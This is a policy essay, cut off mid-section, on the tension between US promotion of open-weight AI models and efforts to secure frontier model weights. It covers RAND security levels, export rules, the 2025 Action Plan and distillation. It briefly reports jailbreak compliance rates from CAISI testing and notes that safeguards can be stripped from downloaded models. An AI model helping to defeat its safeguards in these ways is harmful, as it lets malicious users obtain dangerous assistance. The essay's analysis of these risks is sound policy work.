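# US Support for Open-Weight AI Models and the Push to Secure Frontier Model Weights

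## Model weights, and how publishing them differs from having them stolen

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to support American open-weight models. It also told them to help leading AI companies protect their technology from theft, and the weights of unpublished models are an obvious target. The two instructions seem to conflict, because a foreign intelligence service can download published weights without having to steal them. Whether they do conflict depends on what a copy of the weights lets its holder do, and on how much it matters whether the copy was published or stolen.

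### What weights are, and what a holder can do with them

Training a large AI model means gradually adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. The finished numbers are the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as determining how a model prioritizes different parts of its input, and so how it behaves. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability so far) can take up terabytes but still fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

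Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Besides the weights, a holder needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect), and RAND thought an attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

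Anyone who holds a model's weights can do most of what the developer could, without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists fine-tuning the model (training it further) for a different purpose, combining it with other models, removing its safety mechanisms, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, building it into an agent with access to tools, and passing the result on.

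However, the largest models take a lot of hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A government can make full use of a multi-terabyte file that would be of little use to a teenager with a laptop.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

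The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, sorts models by how much access the developer gives. Developers keep some models entirely in-house. The public can use others, such as Claude 4 and GPT-5 in the report's examples, only through an app or by sending requests from their own software to the company's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on those servers. All of these are closed models, because the weights stay with the developer. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, and has no restrictions on use.

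Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Without the training data and code, nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch, and some developers attach licenses that restrict what users may do, as Meta does with its Llama models. Scientists have good reason to care about the distinction, but it makes little difference to who ends up with a capability, because the weights alone are enough to run the model, change it and pass it on.

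### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer who hosts a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, limit how much they use it, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Tse and colleagues, whose framework was produced jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, call release "one-directional". A company can release a closed model at any time but can't undo the release.

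The available remedies are partial and weak. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version, but each downstream user decides whether to install it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it once for everybody. Licenses can forbid a use without preventing it. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's license prohibited this. The developer also usually cannot see misuse as it happens or trace it afterwards.

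The developer's loss of control is a large part of the appeal for people who download the model. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its patients' data on site, and no supplier can switch the model off. Tse and colleagues say the main benefits of open weights include private deployment, less dependence on a few providers, and independent research into how the models work.

### Theft, publication and distillation

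A thief obtains weights without the company's consent, and the company cannot get them back. It may not discover the theft for a long time, since most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years, according to RAND. The public record may therefore be incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one leak of a top model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

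A state that stole a frontier model would presumably want to keep it to itself, because its advantage would shrink as others got copies. Theft by one state would therefore give the weights to one rival, at least at first. This is a guess about motives, though, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, raises the possibility that a thief strips the safeguards and redistributes the model at scale.

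Publication gives the weights to everyone, including that rival, so it is the bigger leak if measured only by the number of recipients. The owner chooses to publish, but publication is as permanent as theft.

Publication and theft can be compared directly only when they involve the same weights, and they usually involve different models. Closed models have on average been more capable than open-weight ones, so a thief would probably get a better model than the public does. A developer who plans to publish can also prepare by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, testing what a malicious user could do with the model by fine-tuning it, and releasing it to small groups first. A thief takes the model as it stands, possibly before anyone has finished testing it.

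Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it by posing as a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By this account, the developers collected the models' answers without taking their weights. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defenses, also distinguishes training a student model on a teacher's outputs from trying to recover the teacher's weights or architecture.

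Anyone who can ask a model enough questions can distill capabilities from it into a student model. The company that runs the original chose to sell its answers, though not for this purpose. It can close the accounts, but it cannot remove what the student model has already learned, and if the student's maker publishes *its* weights, everyone has them. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals. They get similar models that they can sell for less, and they can deliberately leave out the security protocols.

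Official language tends to run distillation and theft together. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, that is about extracting capabilities from models, with a public list of offenders and sanctions against them. RAND likewise put distillation on its list of ways to attack model weights. The difference matters, though, because a locked and guarded data center does little against an attacker who comes in as a paying customer. (Publishing a model makes the question moot for that model. Anyone can then generate as many outputs as they like on their own machines, with no fake accounts and nobody watching.)

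### What guarding weights involves

RAND's 2024 report listed 38 ways to get at a company's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribed employees, and noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong defenses against one route don't make up for weak defenses against another. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level builds on the ones below it, and the table gives only examples of the measures each one adds.

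| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Staff reach weights only through restricted software |
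| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a fully isolated network |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, aims to make SL5 reachable by 2028 or 2029. It describes a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" where only approved, signed code can run. Each enclave has a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so terabytes of weights cannot be copied out quickly even if every other defense fails.

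RAND has since extended its framework to know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cover the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. They also observe that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so publishing a model may disclose a little of that know-how too.

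### Three reasons to guard weights, and one file

All this is costly and slows research down, so it needs a reason. People offer three, often together.

The *nonproliferation rationale* is that dangerous capabilities should not spread to anyone who might misuse them. Lisa Thiergart, who directs the SL5 task force, says on the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart* page that security keeps unsafe models from malicious states and other malicious actors, and allows more time for work on keeping AI under control. The *lead rationale* is that the United States should stay ahead of China in capability. An essay for the policy institute IFP argues for a national "sprint" to SL5 largely in terms of American strategic interests. The *market and influence rationale* is that the world should build on American AI, and that policy should protect the companies that sell it. This rationale supports guarding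 weights as commercial property, but also publishing some of them. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* argues that the countries that supply open models could gain influence over the standards that others adopt.

A call for better security does not show which of these rationales its author has in mind. *AI Security Priorities* lists lost intellectual property, lost national competitiveness and the abuse of stripped-down models within a few lines of one another, without choosing among them. The rationales have different implications for publishing weights.

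Suppose an American company finishes a model on Monday, keeps its weights under guard overnight, and publishes them on Hugging Face on Tuesday. Officials would treat a copy in the hands of Chinese intelligence on Monday as a serious loss, yet on Tuesday Chinese intelligence can download the same weights like everyone else. RAND wrote in 2024 that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. This raises the question of what purpose guarding the weights before publication served.

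Under the nonproliferation rationale, guarding a model's weights on Monday and publishing them on Tuesday makes sense only if somebody learned something in between. A model that could help build a weapon on Monday can still do so on Tuesday, when many more people have it. The sequence is sensible if the company spent Monday testing the model and found nothing dangerous, because it is prudent to guard a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet. The company might also argue that its release adds little marginal risk (risk beyond what existing models and tools pose) because similar models were already public. That argument supports publishing the weights but weakens the case for having guarded them, since a thief would have gained little that wasn't already available.

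The rationale of preserving a lead depends on how long that lead would last. A year's head start might be worth a great deal, but a day's is worth almost nothing, so publishing a model's weights is reasonable once the company has a better model in-house or China has an equally good one.

Under the market and influence rationale, it makes sense to guard the weights on Monday and publish them on Tuesday. Guarding them protects the owner's choice of whether to sell the model or give it away, and when. A theft on Monday would have taken that choice away, which would harm the company commercially even if it meant to publish. Publishing the weights on Tuesday wins over developers who might otherwise have built on a Chinese model.

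That easy fit is only weak evidence for the market and influence rationale, which is compatible with almost any mixture of guarding and publishing. Policy also rarely requires the same model to be guarded one day and published the next, since a government can want the strongest models guarded and weaker ones published. How far that answers the puzzle depends on how much more capable the guarded models are. If a published model can do nearly everything a guarded one can, most of the guarded model's capabilities are already public.

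## What US policy in 2025 asked for on open models and on security

By the end of 2025, the United States had not set a level of capability above which nobody may publish a model's weights. Such a limit could let a government guard strong models while weaker ones are published. The Biden administration considered restricting open weights in 2024 but decided to wait for better evidence. In its last full week, it placed export controls on the strongest closed models but left developers free to publish weights. The Trump administration withdrew those controls before anyone had to comply with them, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it encouraged open models, which earlier policy had only tolerated.

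### The decision to wait, 2024

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024 and considered three options: restricting publication, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and leaving developers alone or even helping them publish.

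In its chapter on policy approaches, NTIA first considered an option it went on to reject, restricting the availability of model weights for dual-use foundation models (large general-purpose models that could do serious harm if misused). NTIA wrote that restricting models trained on biological data might make it harder to design a biological weapon, and that restricting the most advanced models might stop "countries of concern" from building on American work. The government could ban wide distribution, control exports, or make developers release a model in stages.

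NTIA thought that restricting the publication of model weights would have considerable drawbacks. Outsiders would find it harder to study advanced models, including for safety, and investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules. Restrictions would also fail to prevent some serious harms, since people were already making sexual images of children with published models too small to count as dual-use foundation models. If other capable countries kept publishing weights, the dangers would remain whatever the US did. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

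Promoting openness also had a drawback, because a published model that created new biological or cyber threats would be available to everyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

NTIA recommended monitoring in three steps. The government should first collect evidence on risks and benefits, including the difference in capability between open and closed models. It should then compare that evidence with specified thresholds and act if the risks became significant enough. NTIA left the thresholds to be set later and acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this monitoring.

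Waiting was reasonable on the evidence of 2024, but its weakness is that nobody can undo a release. If officials discover that a published model has crossed a threshold, they can restrict only later models. This kind of monitoring protects the public only if someone tests models before release, or if capabilities grow slowly enough that the first model to cross the threshold does little damage.

### Export controls that stopped at publication

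On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on frontier AI export controls.

The rule created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This count of the arithmetic done in training, including later fine-tuning, is a rough measure of capability. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria yet but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Sending such weights anywhere in the world would require a license, which BIS would normally refuse. Milbank's *BIS Issues New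 Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) describes the main exceptions, which were for recipients in 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, and for companies from those countries or the United States operating anywhere else except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS offered two of the three rationales for guarding weights together, nonproliferation and preserving the American lead. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the published rule, opens by warning that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. In BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to preserve and extend American leadership.

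BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also set detailed requirements for storing controlled weights abroad. Companies would have to keep the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights in six months or less, companies could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Server areas could have no windows, and each site would need either a roving guard patrol or an intruder alarm with a 15-minute response time.

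Several pages of provisions are followed by a one-sentence "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which none of them would prevent a company from deliberately publishing weights, data or code. An American company could keep a model in a secure server room in Warsaw, meter all outgoing data, and still post the weights online without asking for permission.

The new entry on the control list also did not cover weights that counted as "published" under the existing export regulations, as WilmerHale noted. BIS exempted them because it found that the benefits of letting developers publish without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", according to the rule's text as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Milbank likewise said the exemption reflected the government's "present assessment". No model of any kind had reached the threshold,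 so BIS was not yet exempting anything as powerful as the models it meant to control.

Two further exclusions followed from the first. One covered closed models made by giving a published model a modest amount of extra training. The other covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, as measured by training operations. BIS reasoned that nobody planning harm would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a stronger one for free.

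The exclusion is sensible, but it weakens the control as open models improve. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice the threshold, would then need no license. One developer could have freed its competitors' closed models from control by publishing its own, and the exclusion, as BIS announced it, did not require that developer to be American.

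The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected on the day of the announcement, calling the control of closed weights but not open ones a "glaring and counterproductive imbalance" (ITIF, 2025). People who accept that criticism could still disagree about the remedy, since either removing the controls on closed models or adding controls on open ones would restore the balance.

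### The control disappears

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the first US export control on model weights. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime and was working on a replacement, so no company had to comply with the original rule.

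In Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS objects that the Biden-era rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". Neither BIS's objections nor Kessler's promise addressed whether model weights, published or closed, needed their own control.

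The rescission left the underlying law in place, as *Sovereign by necessity?* points out, so Commerce could control weights again without new legislation. But for the time being, the United States had no export rule written for model weights, and the storage requirements had ended along with the license requirement.

### What the Action Plan asks for on open models

Trump ordered an AI action plan in his first week in office. The White House invited public comments, received more than 10,000, and published the plan on July 23, 2025. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House science office that spring and summer, has described himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. Three officials signed it: science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser.

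The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers about 30 subjects in 23 pages, from electricity grids to deepfakes in court. Each subject gets a paragraph or two of reasoning, then a list of recommended actions. The lists for open models and security set no deadlines and assign no money.

The section on open models, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", begins with three practical benefits. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academics need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments. All three benefits would apply in any country, regardless of who made the model.

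The White House also argues that the national interest requires leading open models "founded on American values", which have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. The preceding section, on free speech and objectivity, gives some idea of what those values are. In it, the White House asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The values, then, concern the political content of a model's answers, and a model could satisfy them completely while still being good at writing malware.

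The White House says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government's part is to create a supportive environment. This rules out forcing a company to open its models. It also nearly rules out stopping a company from opening them, although "fundamentally" leaves some room for that.

The five recommended actions are milder than the language that introduces them:

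| Recommended action | Federal bodies named | Is it specific to open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House science office, National Science Foundation (NSF) | No |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing power, models, data and software | National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF pilot that shares such resources | No |
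| Build a lean, lasting organization to run NAIRR | NAIRR | No |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research and development | White House science office | No |
| Bring people together to promote the use of open models by small and medium-sized businesses | NTIA | Yes |

The first action is modeled on commodity markets. A startup that needs thousands of chips for a month might have to sign a much longer contract with a cloud company. A spot market would let it buy just that month, and a forward market would let it fix the price of a later month in advance. This would help developers of open and closed models equally. The same is true of NAIRR and the research plan. They let more people do serious AI research, and some of those people will presumably publish their models.

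Only the last action is specifically about open models. It assigns NTIA to increase their use, a year after the agency had advised the government to monitor open weights for signs of danger. The government had moved from monitoring to promotion, the second and third options in NTIA's report, but only to a limited extent. NTIA had mentioned subsidies and procurement rules as ways to promote openness, and the White House recommended neither for open models.

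### What the plan asks for on security

The introduction to America's AI Action Plan states, as a principle for the whole plan, that the government must prevent advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". Misuse and theft need different remedies, because anyone can misuse a published model without having to steal it.

A separate section, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", covers theft in two sentences and one recommended action. According to the section, government and industry should "balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns", and the government must address security risks to American AI companies and their talent, intellectual property and systems. The recommended action is for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading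 developers against hackers, insiders and other threats.

These measures all rely on cooperation and set no standard for companies to meet. They include nothing like RAND's security levels and don't specify whether the goal is to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

The White House is much more specific about data centers for military and intelligence use. These must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers that RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop. Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are to write new technical standards for them with industry's help. The stated reason is that the government will use AI on some of its most sensitive data, so better protection for any model weights stored there would be a side effect. The commercial data centers where companies train and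 run frontier models get no comparable standard, though a company could adopt the military one.

A third aim of the policy was to spread American AI around the world while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The specific measures proposed for this were checks on the location of advanced chips, better enforcement of chip export controls, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. These measures suggest a narrower meaning of "free-riding" than the literal one, which could include a Chinese company that downloads an American open model and builds a product on it.

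The text does not propose restoring the control on model weights, but it could allow for one, because the White House wants allies to join in controls on the "AI tech stack" and elsewhere defines the full stack as hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

The export section has a similar gap. American companies are to offer the full stack to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", in deals that meet US-approved security requirements. But American open models are available to every country, whether or not it joins the alliance, with no security requirement.

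The White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It expects foreign adversaries to soon have models with risks similar to those found in American frontier models. It therefore wants CAISI to test frontier systems in partnership with their developers. It also wants CAISI to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behavior, track how widely people adopt them, and compare them with American models.

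The remaining actions are to recruit leading AI researchers into federal agencies and to keep the government's national security evaluations up to date. None of them covers the case in which CAISI finds that an American model could help someone build a weapon and the developer still wants to publish the model.

The strongest measure against misuse is in the biosecurity section. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the White House wants this enforced instead of relying on the institutions' word. Screening is a nonproliferation measure applied when someone needs a physical ingredient, so it works whether the would-be attacker got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

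### What the text leaves out

The plan never explicitly calls for securing model weights. Apart from the label "open-weight", the word "weights" appears once, in the passage about academics who need access to them. The omission may not mean much, because the plan's phrase "intellectual property, and systems" covers a file of weights, and a security official would read it that way. But more exact language was available by July 2025. RAND had published a report on securing weights in 2024, and BIS had written storage rules for them in January 2025.

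The Action Plan also does not set a capability level above which developers should keep weights private, or recommend developing one. NTIA had recommended that the government specify thresholds, and BIS had used a numerical threshold, though only for closed models.

Nothing connects the section on open models to the one on dangerous capabilities either. The open-models section does not mention misuse, and publication does not come up in the section on dangerous capabilities. CAISI, which does the testing, has no role in any of the five actions on open models.

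The format may explain some of this. The document covers some 30 subjects in 23 pages, few sections refer to one another, and a list of tasks for agencies is a poor place to settle a hard trade-off. Officials may also have thought that no open model was yet dangerous enough to need a rule. The White House does not say so, though it could easily have included that judgment, which BIS had stated in one sentence in January.

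The plan comes closest to acknowledging a conflict in its remark about balancing "dissemination" with national security. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio evidently knew that spreading a technology can conflict with protecting it. But the remark appears in the section on theft and insiders, concerns "cutting-edge AI technologies" in general, and doesn't specify where the balance lies or who decides it. For open models, the earlier section leaves that decision to the developer.

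Together, the two sections let developers choose which weights to publish and have the government help guard the rest. This is coherent as a policy on property, but it does not stop a developer from publishing a model with dangerous capabilities, because it leaves that decision to each developer. This is partly why critics suspect that the aim is market share.

### What agencies had done by the end of 2025

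The export program started first. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which required Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose full-stack packages for foreign buyers. Each package had to include AI models and measures to keep them secure, but the order did not require the models to be open or closed. Commerce opened the program in October and asked the public how it should work, and comments were still coming in during December. At the end of the year, there was little evidence of whether the program would carry American open models abroad.

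In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, for the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, to build fully open models for scientific research. NSF linked the award to the Action Plan, but the selection must have begun before the plan was released, because the award came only three weeks later. The sum is large for academic computer science but small compared with spending on frontier models. NSF's share is slightly less than the $78 million that RAND gave as the reported cost of training one model, GPT-4.

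On September 30, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with closed American models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, by the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI found that when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

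CAISI carried out several of the plan's instructions at once by comparing capabilities, looking for security flaws and measuring adoption. The jailbreak result matters to a business choosing a model for customers to use, but it matters much less for a determined attacker, who can strip the safeguards out of any open model, including gpt-oss.

The clearest new mandate to protect American companies' own models came from Congress. The annual defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework applies to frontier developers through their military contracts, so it doesn't cover models the military doesn't buy.

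## The argument that the policy pursues market share and influence

The officials behind the Action Plan have said openly that they want American AI to win market share. A stronger claim is that market share and influence are what the policy is for, and that keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading has little to do with it. That argument has five steps:

1. A government that feared the spread of dangerous capabilities would object to publishing a capable model's weights at least as much as to their theft, because publication puts them in more hands.
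2. The US government objects to theft and encourages publication.
3. So fear of spreading dangerous capabilities is not why it guards weights.
4. Theft takes away an American company's power to decide who gets its model and on what terms. Publication uses that power, and can win users for the company and the country.
5. So the government is guarding ownership, sales and standards, and its policy aims at market share and influence.

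This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Published critics state the conclusion and some of the premises, but they mostly do not compare theft with publication.

### Critics who come close

In *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), published six days after the plan, the London institute Chatham House argued that the White House sees the rest of the world as a market that either America or China will supply. It said the White House wants to "tie partners into dependent tech ecosystems", much as Microsoft Office did. The institute was surprised by the plan's support for open models, but not by the motive. A government worried about its sovereignty can run a Chinese open model on its own servers instead of signing a contract with an American provider, and Washington would like it to run an American open model.

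That covers steps 4 and 5 fairly well. However, Chatham House never discussed stolen weights, so it did not reach its conclusion through steps 1 to 3. Its evidence for dependence also comes mainly from the full-stack export packages. Open models create the least dependence of any part of the plan, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, and Chatham House thought they might help countries like Britain build their own industry.

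Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made related criticisms in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues. Kat Duffy objected that the White House framed even old allies as "mere markets to be captured". Sebastian Mallaby wrote that Biden had balanced three objectives (a lead over China, rapid adoption and lower risk) and that Trump was accepting more risk to pursue the first two. He took the support for open models as the clearest sign of this. But a government that accepts more risk for these goals may still care about the risk, so his criticism does not go as far as step 3.

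The published argument closest to step 1 concerns testing. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026), the Georgetown scholar Mark MacCarthy criticized a new federal review program for apparently leaving out open-weight models. He argued that any reason for supervising the safety of closed models applies to open ones too. He opposed banning open models, and he attributed the exclusion partly to a lobbying campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association.

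Government officials had also accepted part of step 1 before the plan existed. NTIA warned in the *Geopolitical Considerations* section of its 2024 report that published weights could undercut American controls on chips.

The best evidence that the policy pursues market share comes from direct statements by White House officials. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told a conference that America should want its technology to become the standard, and that "you can measure that in terms of market share", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said he would count it as a win if American technology made up 80% of the world's computing power in five years. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that September that "the metric is market share", perhaps measured by counting the tokens that models process, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the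 AI race with China* (2025).

Both men were talking about American technology as a whole, and Sacks's 80% figure refers to chips. Both also gave security reasons. Sacks said that losing the race would change the balance of power and affect the military, and that the government had to balance security with market share. Their remarks show that market share is one of the aims, but the argument also depends on the negative claim in step 3, which neither man made.

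### Why a free model can win influence and a stolen one cannot

Step 4 depends on the economic claim that a country can gain by giving away something that costs many millions of dollars to make.

The argument starts with the developers who adopt an open model. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that they can customize it freely, and that over the long term it can cost them much less than continual payments to a closed provider. As they work with the model, they learn its strengths, its typical failures and the best ways to adapt it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a mathematical model of the effect of this experience in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In it, a company that has adapted one developer's model finds it cheaper to adapt the next model in the same family, and a rival's model has to be good enough to make up for the experience the company would lose by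 switching.

Companies make money from open-weight models by selling what customers need alongside them. A customer who downloads weights also needs specialized chips, machine-learning staff and ways to test and monitor the system. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the customers who can manage all this as an important but small subset of AI service customers. Most of the rest will pay someone to run the model for them. Alibaba, for example, publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its own cloud.

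A developer may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants its model. Three days after the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies host the model. Moonshot would lose few sales to those hosts while it had no capacity left to sell, and it would gain users it could not serve itself.

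Economists call it commoditizing a complement when a company makes one product cheap or free so that people buy more of another product used with it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, gives the example of Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does and became the foundation for Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Microsoft was once openly hostile to Linux and now supports it on its own cloud. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* calls American AI companies' open-weight releases "the same move".

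For the United States, the products sold alongside the model are mostly chips and cloud services. Nvidia has roughly 85% of the world market for the processors that companies use to train frontier models, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent them out. Those sales don't depend much on the model's nationality, so they are a much weaker reason to want American open models than to want open models in general. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in an American company's data center earns money for both companies. This may be why Nvidia defended open models in general while some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones.

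The case for American open-weight models depends more on influence. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and startups will never build a frontier model and will adapt open ones instead. The country whose models they adapt would then gain commercially and have a lasting say over technical standards and security. Supporters of open release also make this argument, but they think market share and influence are good reasons for the policy, while critics think they are the wrong ones.

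A stolen model brings none of these benefits to the American company that built it. A spy agency that takes the weights has no reason to recruit developers for the company, and a business that built on them openly would risk being sued. The thief's country might use the model to improve its own products and compete for the same customers. If the thief put the weights online, people around the world might still adapt an American model, but the company would have lost the chance to sell it first and could not choose the license.

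The first of two difficulties with the economics is that openness also helps customers leave. Xu and colleagues assume that published tools and settings make a rival's model easier to adopt. In their economic model, customers stay because of the experience they have gained with a product, and openness can weaken that hold. When customers learn little that is specific to one AI model, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee while it can, and let them go. When they learn more, it restricts openness to keep them. It cuts its fee and opens up again only when they learn a great deal, and even then not completely. Keeping customers is harder still if experience with one AI model carries over to others, because a programmer who started with a free American model might then switch to Qwen with little trouble.

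The other difficulty is that free models can take customers from paid ones. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" after Kimi K3 appeared, because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. *Kimi K3*, an essay in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as the frontier companies' economic Achilles heel. Stout disagrees with Ball, arguing that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers will pay for the best models.

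A government that cared only about OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would therefore be wary of American open models as well as Chinese ones. "Market share and influence" covers two aims that can conflict: selling American models and getting people to use them. The aims are most compatible when free American models are good enough to displace Chinese ones but not good enough to replace the American models for sale.

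### Is publication always worse than theft?

Step 1 seems almost obvious, since an open release gives the weights to everyone, including anyone who would have stolen them. But a government that cared about misuse might still favor some releases, depending on who else could get the capability anyway.

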